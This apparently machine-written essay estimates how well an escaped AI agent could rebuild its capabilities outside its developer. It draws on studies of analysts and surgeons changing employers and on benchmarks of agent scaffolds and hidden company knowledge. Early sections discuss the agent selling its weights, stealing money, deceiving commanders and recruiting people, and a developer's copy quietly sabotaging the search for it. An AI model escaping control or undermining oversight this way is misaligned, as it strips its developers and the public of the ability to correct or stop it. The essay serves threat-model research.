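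An agent selling its weights and the company buying them would each have reason to distrust the other. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962 that buyers can't judge the value of information until they have it, and then no longer need to pay. An agent could partly avoid this by doing sample work for the buyer while keeping the weights to itself. But it could also sell the same weights to other companies, which would make each copy worth less. Once the buyer had the weights, it could refuse to pay, retrain the model or restrict what it did. Leike warns in his essay that an escaped model could itself be a victim of theft, since it might not practice good security.

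A successful sale would also give the agent a new organization, with hardware, permissions and staff. The agent would recover quickly, but it would again depend on an organization that could restrict it. It would be more independent if it sold one copy and kept another, along with the money.

The rival may already have an equally good model. Xu and Shulman assume that the developer has a monopoly, but Hong reports that the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities come from competing companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. In Xu's tests, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored within a percentage point of each other when each used a commercial scaffold. A company with an equal model would pay little for another, though one further behind might pay more, up to the cost of catching up by other means.

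Finally, the developer keeps its own copy of the model. The estimate accounts for the commercial effect of this by halving the profits, but the developer could also use its copy to search for the escaped one. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting under the post, doubted that it could, because the developer's copy might refuse to help or quietly undermine the search, and perhaps no amount of spending on alignment would change that. His argument assumes that the copies have the same goals and that the company can't retrain or replace the one it holds. If other models could do the search, one model's refusal or sabotage would matter much less.

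### Taking resources from a stronger opponent

In another comment under the post, Donald Hobson rejected the whole comparison of resources. It assumes that an agent "has" a definite quantity of them, can increase it only through slow reinvestment, and can survive sabotage by anyone much poorer. Hobson considered all of this false, because money can be stolen, companies can be sabotaged, and an AI that could deceive military commanders would not need weapons of its own. The calculation of 13 years would then be of little use in predicting how fast an escaped agent could gain resources, since it might quickly take what would need many years to earn.

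Kokotajlo agreed, and cited Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who conquered much larger powers with small forces. But local allies made up most of Cortés's army, and disease helped the Spanish in the Americas, though not Afonso in Asia. The closest parallel is therefore an agent that recruits many people, not one that wins by itself. Kokotajlo also noted that the agent and its developer would fight under different constraints: laws and ethics would restrict the developer, but the developer could call on a government to use force.

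Hobson's point also applies to the escaped agent's resources, since a cloud company can cancel the agent's machine rentals and the police can seize its accounts.

### Where the two views part

The disagreement over portability and recovery time comes down to five points.

| Disputed point | If the organization is the source of power | If the agent could rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The company's scaffold contains years of engineering that the agent can't easily repeat | A strong model can copy a good scaffold or write one within a day |
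| Firm-specific facts | Most valuable work depends on them, and many are unwritten | Many goals don't require them, and the written ones can leave as files |
| Speed of relearning | Without correction, the agent keeps making the same mistakes | Practice and notes restore most of its performance in days or weeks |
| Permissions and hardware | Institutions refuse them, or cancel them once they notice | The agent can buy them, steal them or get people to supply them |
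| Operators | The agent goes wrong without people who know the work and catch its errors | The agent can check its own work and hire people for the rest |

An agent could work on several of these at once, so its recovery time would depend mostly on the slowest essential part. If it wrote a scaffold in 12 hours but took three months to find reliable hardware, it would need at least three months to recover.

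## What skilled people lose when they change employers

An escaped agent would keep its general ability but lose most of what surrounded it. Stock analysts who join another bank and surgeons who operate at a second hospital go through a milder version of this, and researchers have measured how well they perform.

### Star analysts who changed banks

*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. These analysts study the companies in one industry and advise large investors on those companies' shares. Every year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks money managers which analysts helped them most and ranks the top four in each industry. The study counted anyone on these lists as a star, and fewer than 5 percent of analysts qualified in 1996.

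Analysts suit this kind of study because little else in their work changes when they switch firms. Most stay in the New York area, cover the same industry and serve the same clients. Groysberg and colleagues interviewed people on Wall Street, and 85 percent of them believed that an analyst's performance didn't depend on the firm.

The data contradicted them. Performance fell by about 20 percent on average after a move and was still below its old level five years later. That is a portability of about 0.8 and a recovery time of more than five years. But the article reports that 46 percent of analysts did poorly in the year after a move, and it doesn't make clear whether the 20 percent is an average for all movers or only for that 46 percent. If the other 54 percent lost nothing, portability for the whole group would be about 0.9.

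One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill would have found in less than an hour. Star analysts who moved also lost effectiveness because new colleagues resented their pay, avoided them and withheld information, and because they themselves were slow to give up habits that had worked before.

The loss varied greatly with the kind of move. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) compared analysts who moved to weaker, equal and stronger firms, and also compared those who moved alone with those who brought colleagues. *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* looked at what the new firm wanted the analyst to do.

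| Kind of move | Effect on the analyst's performance |
|---|---|
| To a firm with weaker capabilities | One of the largest declines |
| To a firm with equal capabilities | A decline for two years |
| To a firm with stronger capabilities | No significant decline |
| Alone | One of the largest declines |
| With other team members | No significant decline |
| To start a new activity | A short-term and a long-term decline |
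| To reinforce an existing activity | A short-term decline only |

How much analysts lost also depended on which employer they left. *Chasing Stars* (Anand, 2012), a review of Groysberg's book of the same name, reports that analysts lost most when they left Merrill Lynch or Goldman Sachs, which invested heavily in training people to work the bank's way. Those who left Credit Suisse First Boston or Salomon Brothers lost least. Women, who made up 18 percent of the sample, had no significant decline. Groysberg's explanation is that men's social circles inside the banks often excluded women, so they had built relationships with clients, other analysts and the companies they covered, which they could keep when they moved.

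Analysts who moved up to one of the six biggest banks gained resources but did no better than before, which doesn't fit easily with the view that power comes from the organization. Perhaps the new resources only made up for the local knowledge they had lost. The ranking may also hide improvement, since an analyst already ranked first in an industry can't rise any further.

The studies also have two general weaknesses. Banks probably tend to hire analysts just after their best years, and some of those analysts would have fallen in the ranking even if they had stayed. This can't easily explain why analysts who moved with their teams held steady, unless banks chose whole teams more carefully. The ranking is also based on votes by clients, who judge service and accessibility as well as forecasts. An analyst whose forecasts were as good as ever could lose votes because the new bank had a weaker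 sales force.

Groysberg and colleagues also cite Klaas Baks's study of 2,086 mutual fund managers, which attributed 30 percent of a fund's performance to the manager and 70 percent to the institution. A manager who changes employers wouldn't necessarily lose that 70 percent, because the new institution also contributes to performance, but an escaped agent might have no new institution.

### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

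People who change jobs also get older and more experienced, which makes the effect of the move harder to isolate. Huckman and Pisano avoided this problem in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003) by studying surgeons who worked at several hospitals at about the same time. Their data, also used in the final 2006 version, cover more than 38,000 heart bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30 percent of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital. Most were contractors, while the nurses, anesthesiologists and technicians each worked for a single hospital.

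Huckman and Pisano estimated each patient's chance of dying in the hospital, taking into account how ill the patient was and the recent results of the surgeon and the hospital. They then tested whether that chance depended on how many bypasses the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, and where. About 18 more operations at the same hospital were associated with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the chance of death, almost a fifth of the typical 1.8 percent. Ten more operations at other hospitals were associated with a fall of 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

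A surgeon may do better at a familiar hospital because the team works well together, or because a surgeon who brings in many patients may be able to demand the best nurses. Huckman and Pisano tried to separate these explanations by controlling for each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations. Practice at the same hospital still had a clear benefit, but the evidence that it helped more than practice elsewhere became weaker. If the two kinds of practice were equally useful, a gap that large would now arise by chance about 13 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent before.

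Surgeons might also take more of their patients to the hospital where they get the best results, which would reverse cause and effect. Using the previous quarter's operations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a surgeon who has always done better at one hospital would produce the same pattern.

How large the loss looks depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Huckman and Pisano calculate that if a typical surgeon who splits operations 60/40 between two hospitals did them all at the main one, mortality would fall from 3.00 to 2.68 percent. That is about a tenth fewer deaths, but survival rises only from 97.0 to 97.3 percent. An agent might likewise have a portability near 1 when measured by successful tasks and still make noticeably more mistakes, which would matter if one mistake could reveal it to the people looking for it.

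Returning employees provide another test of whether experience in an organization helps people perform better there. *In with the old* (2021) compared 2,053 people whom a large health care organization had rehired with 10,858 new hires over eight years. The rehired employees performed better, especially in jobs that required a lot of internal coordination. Part of their advantage may come from selection, because an employer knows which former staff were good.

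### General skills in unusual combinations

Human capital is economists' term for the skills and knowledge that make people productive. Gary Becker, who developed the theory in the 1960s, divided it into general human capital, useful at many firms, and firm-specific human capital, useful at only one. Knowing a programming language is general, while knowing whom to ask about a fault in the billing system is firm-specific. Much firm-specific knowledge is tacit.

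In *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, Lazear (2003) doubted that such local knowledge was valuable enough to explain what workers lose when they leave. The usual examples, such as knowing where the restrooms are, seem trivial beside everything else people learn at work. Yet in many studies, an extra year with the same employer raises pay by almost as much as an extra year of work in general. In his model, published in final form in 2009, every skill is general, but firms need skills in different proportions. His example is a tax-software start-up whose managers needed to know some tax law, some economics and some Java programming. Many firms need one of these skills, but hardly any need all three in the same mixture.

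With two skills, A and B, a worker's value to a firm is

value = w × A + (1 − w) × B

where w is the weight that the firm gives to skill A. Suppose that a worker has 10 units of A and 4 of B, and that the old firm's weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The worker's value there is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. At a new firm with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. Portability is 5.8/8.8, or 66 percent, although the worker has forgotten nothing.

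The worker can recover by learning more of skill B. With 7 units of it, the worker's value at the new firm is 7.9, or 90 percent of the old level. With 9 units, it is 9.3, higher than before the move. Recovery time in this model therefore depends on how long the worker takes to learn the skills the new firm values.

A worker can also limit the loss by searching for a better match. If a second firm has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the worker is worth 8.2 there, and portability is 93 percent without any new learning. Lazear therefore predicts smaller losses where workers have many offers. An escaped agent that could search thousands of online jobs would have this advantage, if clients would deal with it.

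The model also explains why some workers are more exposed than others. When a worker decides what to learn, an extra unit of skill A is worth

p × (weight at the present firm) + (1 − p) × (average weight elsewhere)

where p is the chance of staying. If the present firm's weight is 0.8 and the average elsewhere is 0.5, this comes to 0.77 for someone with a 90 percent chance of staying, and 0.53 for someone with a 10 percent chance. People who expect to stay therefore specialize in what their employer wants, and lose more if they have to leave. In one of Lazear's simulations, workers had a 90 percent chance of staying and each firm wanted only one of the two skills. Those who moved earned about 53 percent as much as those who stayed. When the chance of staying was 30 percent and firms' weights were spread evenly, they earned 91 percent.

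A general-purpose AI model resembles a worker who is very unlikely to stay with one employer, because its developer trains it to be useful to many customers. Its weights should therefore lose little value when they move from one company to another, unless the first company has trained the model further for its own work. The loss could be greater if the agent had to do a different kind of job. An agent that is excellent at programming but mediocre at winning over strangers might be worth much less if it had to find its own customers.

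Some evidence supports Lazear's view. Poletaev and Robinson, in *Human capital specificity*, used American surveys of people who had lost their jobs and found that a fall in wages had more to do with a change in the mix of skills than with a change of industry or occupation as such. But Lazear's model leaves out accounts, equipment and colleagues, and colleagues seem to matter. Raffiee and Byun (2020), in *Revisiting the Portability of Performance Paradox*, studied lobbyists in the United States. The lobbyists' performance also fell after a move, but by less and for a shorter time if they kept useful relationships or if their skills complemented those of the new firm. Skills similar to the new firm's did not help.

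How much skilled people lose also depends on the type of job. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* draws this conclusion from research on professional football players and applies it to finance. Brokers who sell to individual customers should be easier to hire from outside than salespeople who serve large institutions, because institutional salespeople more often work in teams.

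### Where an agent differs from an employee

Some of the things that cause people's losses would not affect an agent. Nobody would resent its salary, and it would have no reputation as a star to defend. It can also limit its losses in ways people can't, because files can be copied.

The analysts who moved with their teams had no significant decline, and a group of agents could also leave as a complete team. For example, someone could copy ten agents that had been writing, testing and reviewing code together, along with their instructions. But the analysts' teams sometimes included salespeople and traders. The equivalent colleagues in an agent's work are often human, so the ten copies would still lack them.

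An agent could also take its memory files with it, whereas the analyst from Merrill Lynch had to start again with an empty spreadsheet. The files would be most useful at a similar company and least useful for unrelated work.

Agents can also practice in parallel. A surgeon who worked at several hospitals did about 33 bypass operations a quarter, while 33 copies of an agent could each do one task in the same hour. No copy would have the experience of all 33 unless they pooled what they had learned, and experiments on relearning by agents test how well this works. The surgeons' results also suggest that practice in the wrong place may not help, so an agent could rehearse on a thousand imitation billing systems and still not know the quirks of the real one.

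In other ways an escaped agent would be much worse off than any of these people. The analysts and surgeons were still legal persons, with bank accounts, qualifications and names that others recognized. The analysts also kept their clients, whose votes decided the analysts' ranking. But an agent's outside contacts might stop dealing with it as soon as its former company warned them.

Every analyst who moved also had a new employer that wanted the move to succeed. Goldman Sachs built up its other departments in a star's field before the star arrived, and its sales force encouraged clients to accept the newcomer's recommendations. Even so, only three of the 24 banks that Groysberg and colleagues studied in depth integrated the stars they hired. An escaped copy would have no employer. The closest comparison is an analyst who moves alone to a weaker firm to start a new activity, which combines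 the worst kinds of move in the table. Even that analyst has an office and a salary. A 20 percent loss is therefore a poor guide to how much worse an escaped copy would do at its old job.

The human studies apply better to an agent lawfully deployed at another firm. Groysberg and colleagues found that the performance of stars who replaced a departed analyst did not decline, because they filled a vacancy and could use what the firm already had. An agent that took over from another agent, with the same tools and a full set of notes, would be in a similar position.

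## How much performance depends on the software around the model

Researchers can test how much an agent depends on its scaffold, the software around the model, by giving one model the same tasks in two different scaffolds and counting how many it completes in each. It is harder to tell what mattered when an analyst changes banks, because the databases, colleagues and sales force all change at once. The results for agents look contradictory, since some changes of scaffold cut a model's score in half, while others change it no more than rerunning the same agent does.

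### From a single loop to several roles

The simplest scaffold is a loop with one tool, a command line. Suppose it runs the billing agent. The scaffold sends the model a description of the fault and a note that it may run commands. The model replies with a command, such as a search of the code for the word "retry". The scaffold runs the search, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back. This repeats until the model replies without a command, which the scaffold treats as the end of the task. The open-source scaffold mini-SWE-agent does little more than this.

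Such a loop fails in predictable ways. In Xu's experiment, four models rewrote their own 49-line scaffold, and their changes show which repairs come first. A broad search can print tens of millions of characters, far more than the model can take in, so the next request fails and the task ends. All four models made the scaffold shorten long outputs, set time limits for commands, and added "compaction", which deletes or shortens old messages when the history grows too long. Three also added a completion check, in which the scaffold prompts the model, once it stops issuing commands, to confirm that it has delivered what the task required.

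Larger scaffolds split the work among several roles, usually by calling the same model with different instructions. A planner breaks the task into steps, an actor carries them out, and a reviewer looks for mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a reviewer into its own scaffold that starts with only the original task and the files, on the grounds that a model checking its work with the whole history in view tends to repeat its earlier thinking. In Triframe, a scaffold that METR built, one call suggests a strategy before every action, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then runs only the top-rated action. Some scaffolds also keep notes that later sessions can read.

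These additions require extra calls to the model and can hurt performance. For example, the compaction that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for long tasks sometimes deleted a simulated bank customer's request.

### Large gaps

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds. GAIA's questions are written for general assistants and require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a simple ReAct loop, the second had a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a full plan before starting work. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56 percent of questions correctly with the simple loop and 84 percent with the planner, actor and rater. An agent that moved from the better of these two scaffolds to the worse would have a portability of 0.67 (56/84).

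The stronger Claude models depended less on the scaffold on the easier questions, but not on the harder ones. Before collecting any data, Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on it, which seems plausible because a strong model might plan and check its work without a program to make it do so. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest, depended on its scaffold the most. The gap was 17 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

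The 28-point gap leaves out about a fifth of Opus 4.7's attempts at the harder questions with the two more elaborate scaffolds. Starace excluded them because a fault in Anthropic's service ended them. Counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The scaffolds' tools also differed. The simple loop had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and their estimated benefits for Opus 4.7 were nearly equal in Starace's statistical model. The tools may therefore explain as much of the gap as the planning and reviewing do. The structure clearly mattered for Haiku 4.5, which answered only 22.6 percent of the easier questions with the plan-first scaffold, far less than with the three roles.

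Scores also varied widely with the scaffold on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific papers' results from their code and data. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Kapoor reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with the benchmark team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78 percent with Claude Code. (Corrections to the grading later raised the 78 to 95.) The older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code. Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

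*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects many such cases to argue that scaffolds often matter more than the choice among similarly capable models. The table shows some of them and the CORE-Bench result. Portability here is the lower score divided by the higher.

| Model | Test | Lower score | Higher score | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
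| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% (general-purpose scaffold) | 46% (SWE-Agent) | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% (general-purpose scaffold) | 68% (SWE-Agent) | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Bench | 42% (CORE-Agent) | 78% (Claude Code) | 0.54 |
| Grok 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 58.6% (SWE-agent) | 72–75% (developer's scaffold) | 0.78–0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (standard test scaffold) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 0.83 |

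An agent can perform better with a smaller scaffold. Zhang and colleagues also cite the software company Vercel, where an agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 percent when engineers cut its tools from 15 to 2.

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to repair real faults in open-source programs. The most elaborate scaffold checked the model's work at every step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The simplest did none of this and didn't retry failed tool calls. Changing the scaffold moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5. The difference is partly due to the design, because the researchers chose models with similar scores on a public leaderboard and built the scaffolds to differ.

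### Small gaps

METR also tested Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, and found no benefit over its own simple ReAct loop. The February 2026 test compared time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes about half the time. When METR resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code gave the longer time horizon in 50.7 percent of samples. Quadrupling the limit on how much text Opus 4.5 could process in Claude Code barely changed the result. METR also compared OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, using GPT-5, and Codex gave the longer time horizon in 14.5 percent of samples.

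METR notes that people usually check the work of Claude Code and Codex as they use them, while its own tests have no human user. In those tests, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. An escaped agent would also have no user, so the tests may resemble its situation more closely than a programmer's everyday use of these tools does.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight models GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The task accounted for 32 percent of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7 percent and the scaffold for 0.3 percent. Nearly all of the rest was variation between attempts. GLM-5.3's scores in the three scaffolds were within a point of each other, and Kimi K3's were within two.

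The choice of scaffold can still matter, despite the 0.3 percent figure. The models solved between 84 and 98 percent of the tasks, which left little room for any factor, including the choice of model, to make a difference. Dan and colleagues also compared only three models and three working scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds would not install on some of the test machines until the researchers patched them, and would have scored zero there without the patches. Even between working scaffolds, the gap was larger for Inkling, which solved 91.6 percent of the tasks with OpenCode and 84.1 percent with Pi, another open-source scaffold.

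Many published gaps may be partly luck, because researchers usually test each combination of model and scaffold only once. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore repeated their runs, testing seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically reversed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same agent, while changing the model reversed 26 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Removing either Claude Code's file-editing tools or its command line changed Claude Opus 5's score by at most one task, presumably because the model did the same work with the tools it still had.

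Scaffolds have a clearer effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a much larger difference with two other models. Success rates in three open-source scaffolds differed by no more than 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) per solved task as Goose did. Differences in how the scaffolds count tokens may explain part of this. A company can cover such costs more easily than an escaped agent that has to earn the money for its own computing, so a wasteful scaffold could limit how much the agent does even if its success rate stayed the same.

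### Poor fit and missing tools

The small gaps mostly come from comparisons between popular scaffolds that researchers had connected carefully to the test. In many of the large gaps, one scaffold lacked something the task required or didn't suit the model. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one.

A single missing function can make a scaffold less effective. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved 8 to 9 points fewer with OpenCode than with the other two scaffolds. In 34 attempts, the model's reply reached the maximum length and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, didn't prompt it to continue; 33 of those attempts failed. Xu's results are similar. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement came on tasks where the original loop had crashed or run out of time, and wrong answers were no less common overall.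 For GLM-5.3, however, more than half of the improvement came from turning wrong answers into right ones, so a scaffold can also improve a model's reasoning.

It is hard to predict which scaffold will suit a model. *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports that GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5 percent with OpenCode but only 30.8 percent with Cline, another open-source scaffold. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-3.5-Flash scored 10.5 and 14.1 points higher with Cline than with OpenCode. On Liu and Han's hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent, although OpenCode had done badly with Qwen3.8-27B.

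An agent that could try several public scaffolds would soon notice if one worked very badly with it, but it would need much longer to detect small differences. Liu and Han calculate that a test of 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, while a test of 445 tasks detects a 5-point difference 80% of the time.

The evidence for small gaps also comes mostly from programming. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how consistently models rank across different scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistency was 0.85 on CORE-Bench but only 0.15 on a test of using websites, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58. They also found signs that changing the scaffold often changes which tasks an agent solves but not how many. An escaped agent would have to do much of its work through websites, so results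 from programming tests may make its move look easier than it would be.

### How hard a scaffold is to rebuild

A competent scaffold for programming is small and free. mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of code, and Opus 5.5 did as well with it as with Claude Code on Liu and Han's hardest tasks. Codex has about a million lines. *Harness Engineering: Anatomy, Architecture, and Evolution of Coding Agents*, a study of eleven scaffolds' source code, finds that a substantial share of the extra code provides safety restrictions, a user interface and ways to add features. An escaped agent could do without most of that code, and the restrictions exist partly to confine it.

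A model produces text only when a program calls it, so weights on a disk can't write their own scaffold. Either the agent has to supply the first scaffold before it leaves, or someone else does, such as the person who copied the weights. Once that scaffold works well enough to run the model's commands, the agent can use it to install or write a better one.

Xu's results suggest that strong models can take this second step. On five benchmarks not used in the rewriting, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 70.9 percent with its own scaffold and 71.2 percent with Codex. But adapting a scaffold to new work can make it worse for old work. Two more rounds of rewriting raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on tasks with images and video by about 10 points, but lowered its average on the original five benchmarks by 2.7 points. Most of that drop came from a new rule that made one category of tasks impossible. The new version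 replaced the old one without being compared with it first, so an agent that kept some old tasks for testing might have caught the mistake.

*TransHarness* (2026) cautions that a scaffold that improves through practice on one benchmark may only be adapting to that benchmark's peculiarities. It also says that improving scaffolds this way has mainly helped minimal ones, and that strong models in mature scaffolds are harder to improve. The second limit would matter little to an escaped agent, which would start with a minimal scaffold and only need to catch up with a mature one.

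The agent may not have to rewrite its scaffold itself. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) used an automatic process to improve a scaffold for one model, then tested it unchanged with five others, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately. All five did better than with the original scaffold. If people publish scaffolds like this, an agent too weak to improve its own could download one.

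### Models trained on one firm's tools

Developers often train a model on tasks inside a particular scaffold. The model may then learn that scaffold's command formats and conventions, and do worse without them. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested this with open models trained in one scaffold, OpenHands. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by two of these models and by the models they were built from.

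| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before the training | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, after it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, before the training | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, after it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the training causes the drop, since scores vary much more between scaffolds after it than before. That is true in percentage points, but the results for portability are mixed. Between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, training raised the first model's portability from 0.28 to 0.71 and lowered the second's from 0.56 to 0.41. Both models did better after training in almost every scaffold, including unfamiliar ones. The exception was SWE-Lego in OpenCode, because OpenCode couldn't parse the format of the model's commands. A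 short program to translate between the two formats might recover much of that loss.

Other experiments also show that the fit between model and software matters and that varied training helps. *Orchard* (2026) reports that models solved 53.5 to 57.9 percent of tasks in the scaffold they had trained in, and 19.0 to 28.0 percent in a different one. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained only in a scaffold called ZeroClaw gained 13.5 points there and 4.6 points in Codex, which it had never used. When it also trained in Codex and a third scaffold, it gained 20.3 points in Codex. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a system that improves a model and its tools together. Removing the tools afterward lowered the model's score by up to 7.7 points.

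The models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading commercial models, which seem to depend less on their developers' scaffolds. In Liu and Han's tests, Opus 5.5 did no better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in other scaffolds on the hardest tasks, and about 2 points better on the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hardest tasks in DeepSeek's own scaffold and between 19 and 23 in the other three. However, a research model that a company keeps for its own use might have been trained only with in-house tools, and its performance could drop more in outside software.

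Even that model would have some help replacing its tools. A scaffold normally sends the model a description of every tool with each request, so an agent could record the tools' names and formats before leaving and write programs that accept the same commands. But a replacement for a tool that searches a company's records would have no records to search.

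## Facts that only the organization holds

A company's records can mislead an agent that reads them correctly. For example, a salesperson marks a deal as lost and picks "timing" from a fixed list of reasons, but on a recorded call the customer blames an outage. People who worked on the deal know the real reason, but a new agent that checks only the sales system will get it wrong. Such facts are hidden knowledge, which the organization relies on and other records imply, but no document or question states. Hidden knowledge is easier to pass on than tacit knowledge because anyone who knows such a fact can state it in a sentence.

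*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can recover hidden knowledge. The researchers work for Eon, which sells data products and so has a commercial interest in showing that agents need more than access to raw records. They generated a fictional financial-technology company with 250 customers, 2,500 deals, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. Agents could read all of this data, but not change it, through imitations of common business software such as Salesforce and Zendesk.

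### A promise on a recorded call

One question is what service credit the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics. A service credit is a discount a company gives when it fails to provide the service its contract promises. The agent has to give the credit's percentage, the month it starts and how many months it lasts.

The contract in the sales system runs from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024 and shows a credit of 0 percent. But on a call in August 2024, a salesperson promised Dovewood a credit of five percentage points for every calendar month of the contract in which it had to open an urgent support ticket, up to a total of 15 percent. The credit would run from the first such month. The salesperson admitted that the contract didn't mention any of this.

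The promise contains a rule but no dates, so the agent has to look for those in the support system. Dovewood had opened eleven tickets. Four were urgent, and they fell in December 2023 and in March, May and September 2024. Four months at five points each would make 20 percent, so the cap applies:

credit = min(15, 5 × 4) = 15 percent

The credit starts in December 2023 and covers the ten months to the end of the contract. Twelve agents tried this question three times each, and 10 of the 36 attempts were correct.

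### Stated rules and hidden facts

Gruenbaum and colleagues compared eight questions like this one with 27 questions whose rules are all stated in the question or in a company document. For one of the 27, an agent has to find what percentage of customers in each size class have an urgent ticket still open. This means matching 250 customers with 3,000 tickets, which is tedious but doesn't require guessing what the company means.

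Each of six models worked in two scaffolds, only one of which let the model run code it had written. The agents had one attempt at each question with stated rules and three at each question that depended on hidden knowledge.

| Model | Stated rules, no code (of 27) | Stated rules, with code (of 27) | Hidden knowledge, no code (of 24) | Hidden knowledge, with code (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not run | 25 | 18 | 15 |
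| Claude Sonnet 5 | not run | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 24 | 13 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Running code helped GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal when the rules were stated, probably because a script can go through thousands of records that the model would otherwise have to read itself. An agent that left its company could easily regain this ability, since scaffolds normally include a tool for running code. Code made no clear difference on the hidden-knowledge questions, where a script can read every record but can't identify the one the company trusts.

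Claude Sonnet 5 did as well as Claude Fable 5.1 when the rules were stated, but gave far fewer correct answers when they were hidden. A model's general ability can therefore make up for some missing local knowledge, and ordinary tests may not show which models can do this. The study didn't include agents that already knew the hidden facts. If such an agent answered correctly in all 24 attempts, Claude Fable 5.1's portability to an unfamiliar company would be 18/24, or 0.75, and GPT-5.6 Sol's would be below 0.1. The questions were chosen because they depend on local facts.

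### Records that look alike

The agents' performance depended on the clue. When somebody stated the rule on a call, Claude Fable 5.1 without code was right in all twelve attempts. Both it and GPT-6 Astra always worked out from an old report how the company calculated a salesperson's expected sales. In another question, two sales systems gave different amounts for the same deal, and the clue was a note in one system naming the other as the authority. Claude Fable 5.1 was right every time.

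Almost every agent failed two questions because only dates identified the right record. One asked which of three renewal offers a customer had signed. Each offer's price had an expiry date, and only one offer was still valid on the day of signing. The other asked which engineer had the most planned features still open, when one of the company's two lists of planned features was out of date. The agents answered these questions correctly in 1 of 72 attempts. (The paper's abstract gives the total as 84, but twelve agents with three attempts at each of two questions make 72.) GPT-5.6 Luna gave the one correct answer, but failed all its other attempts at the eight questions.

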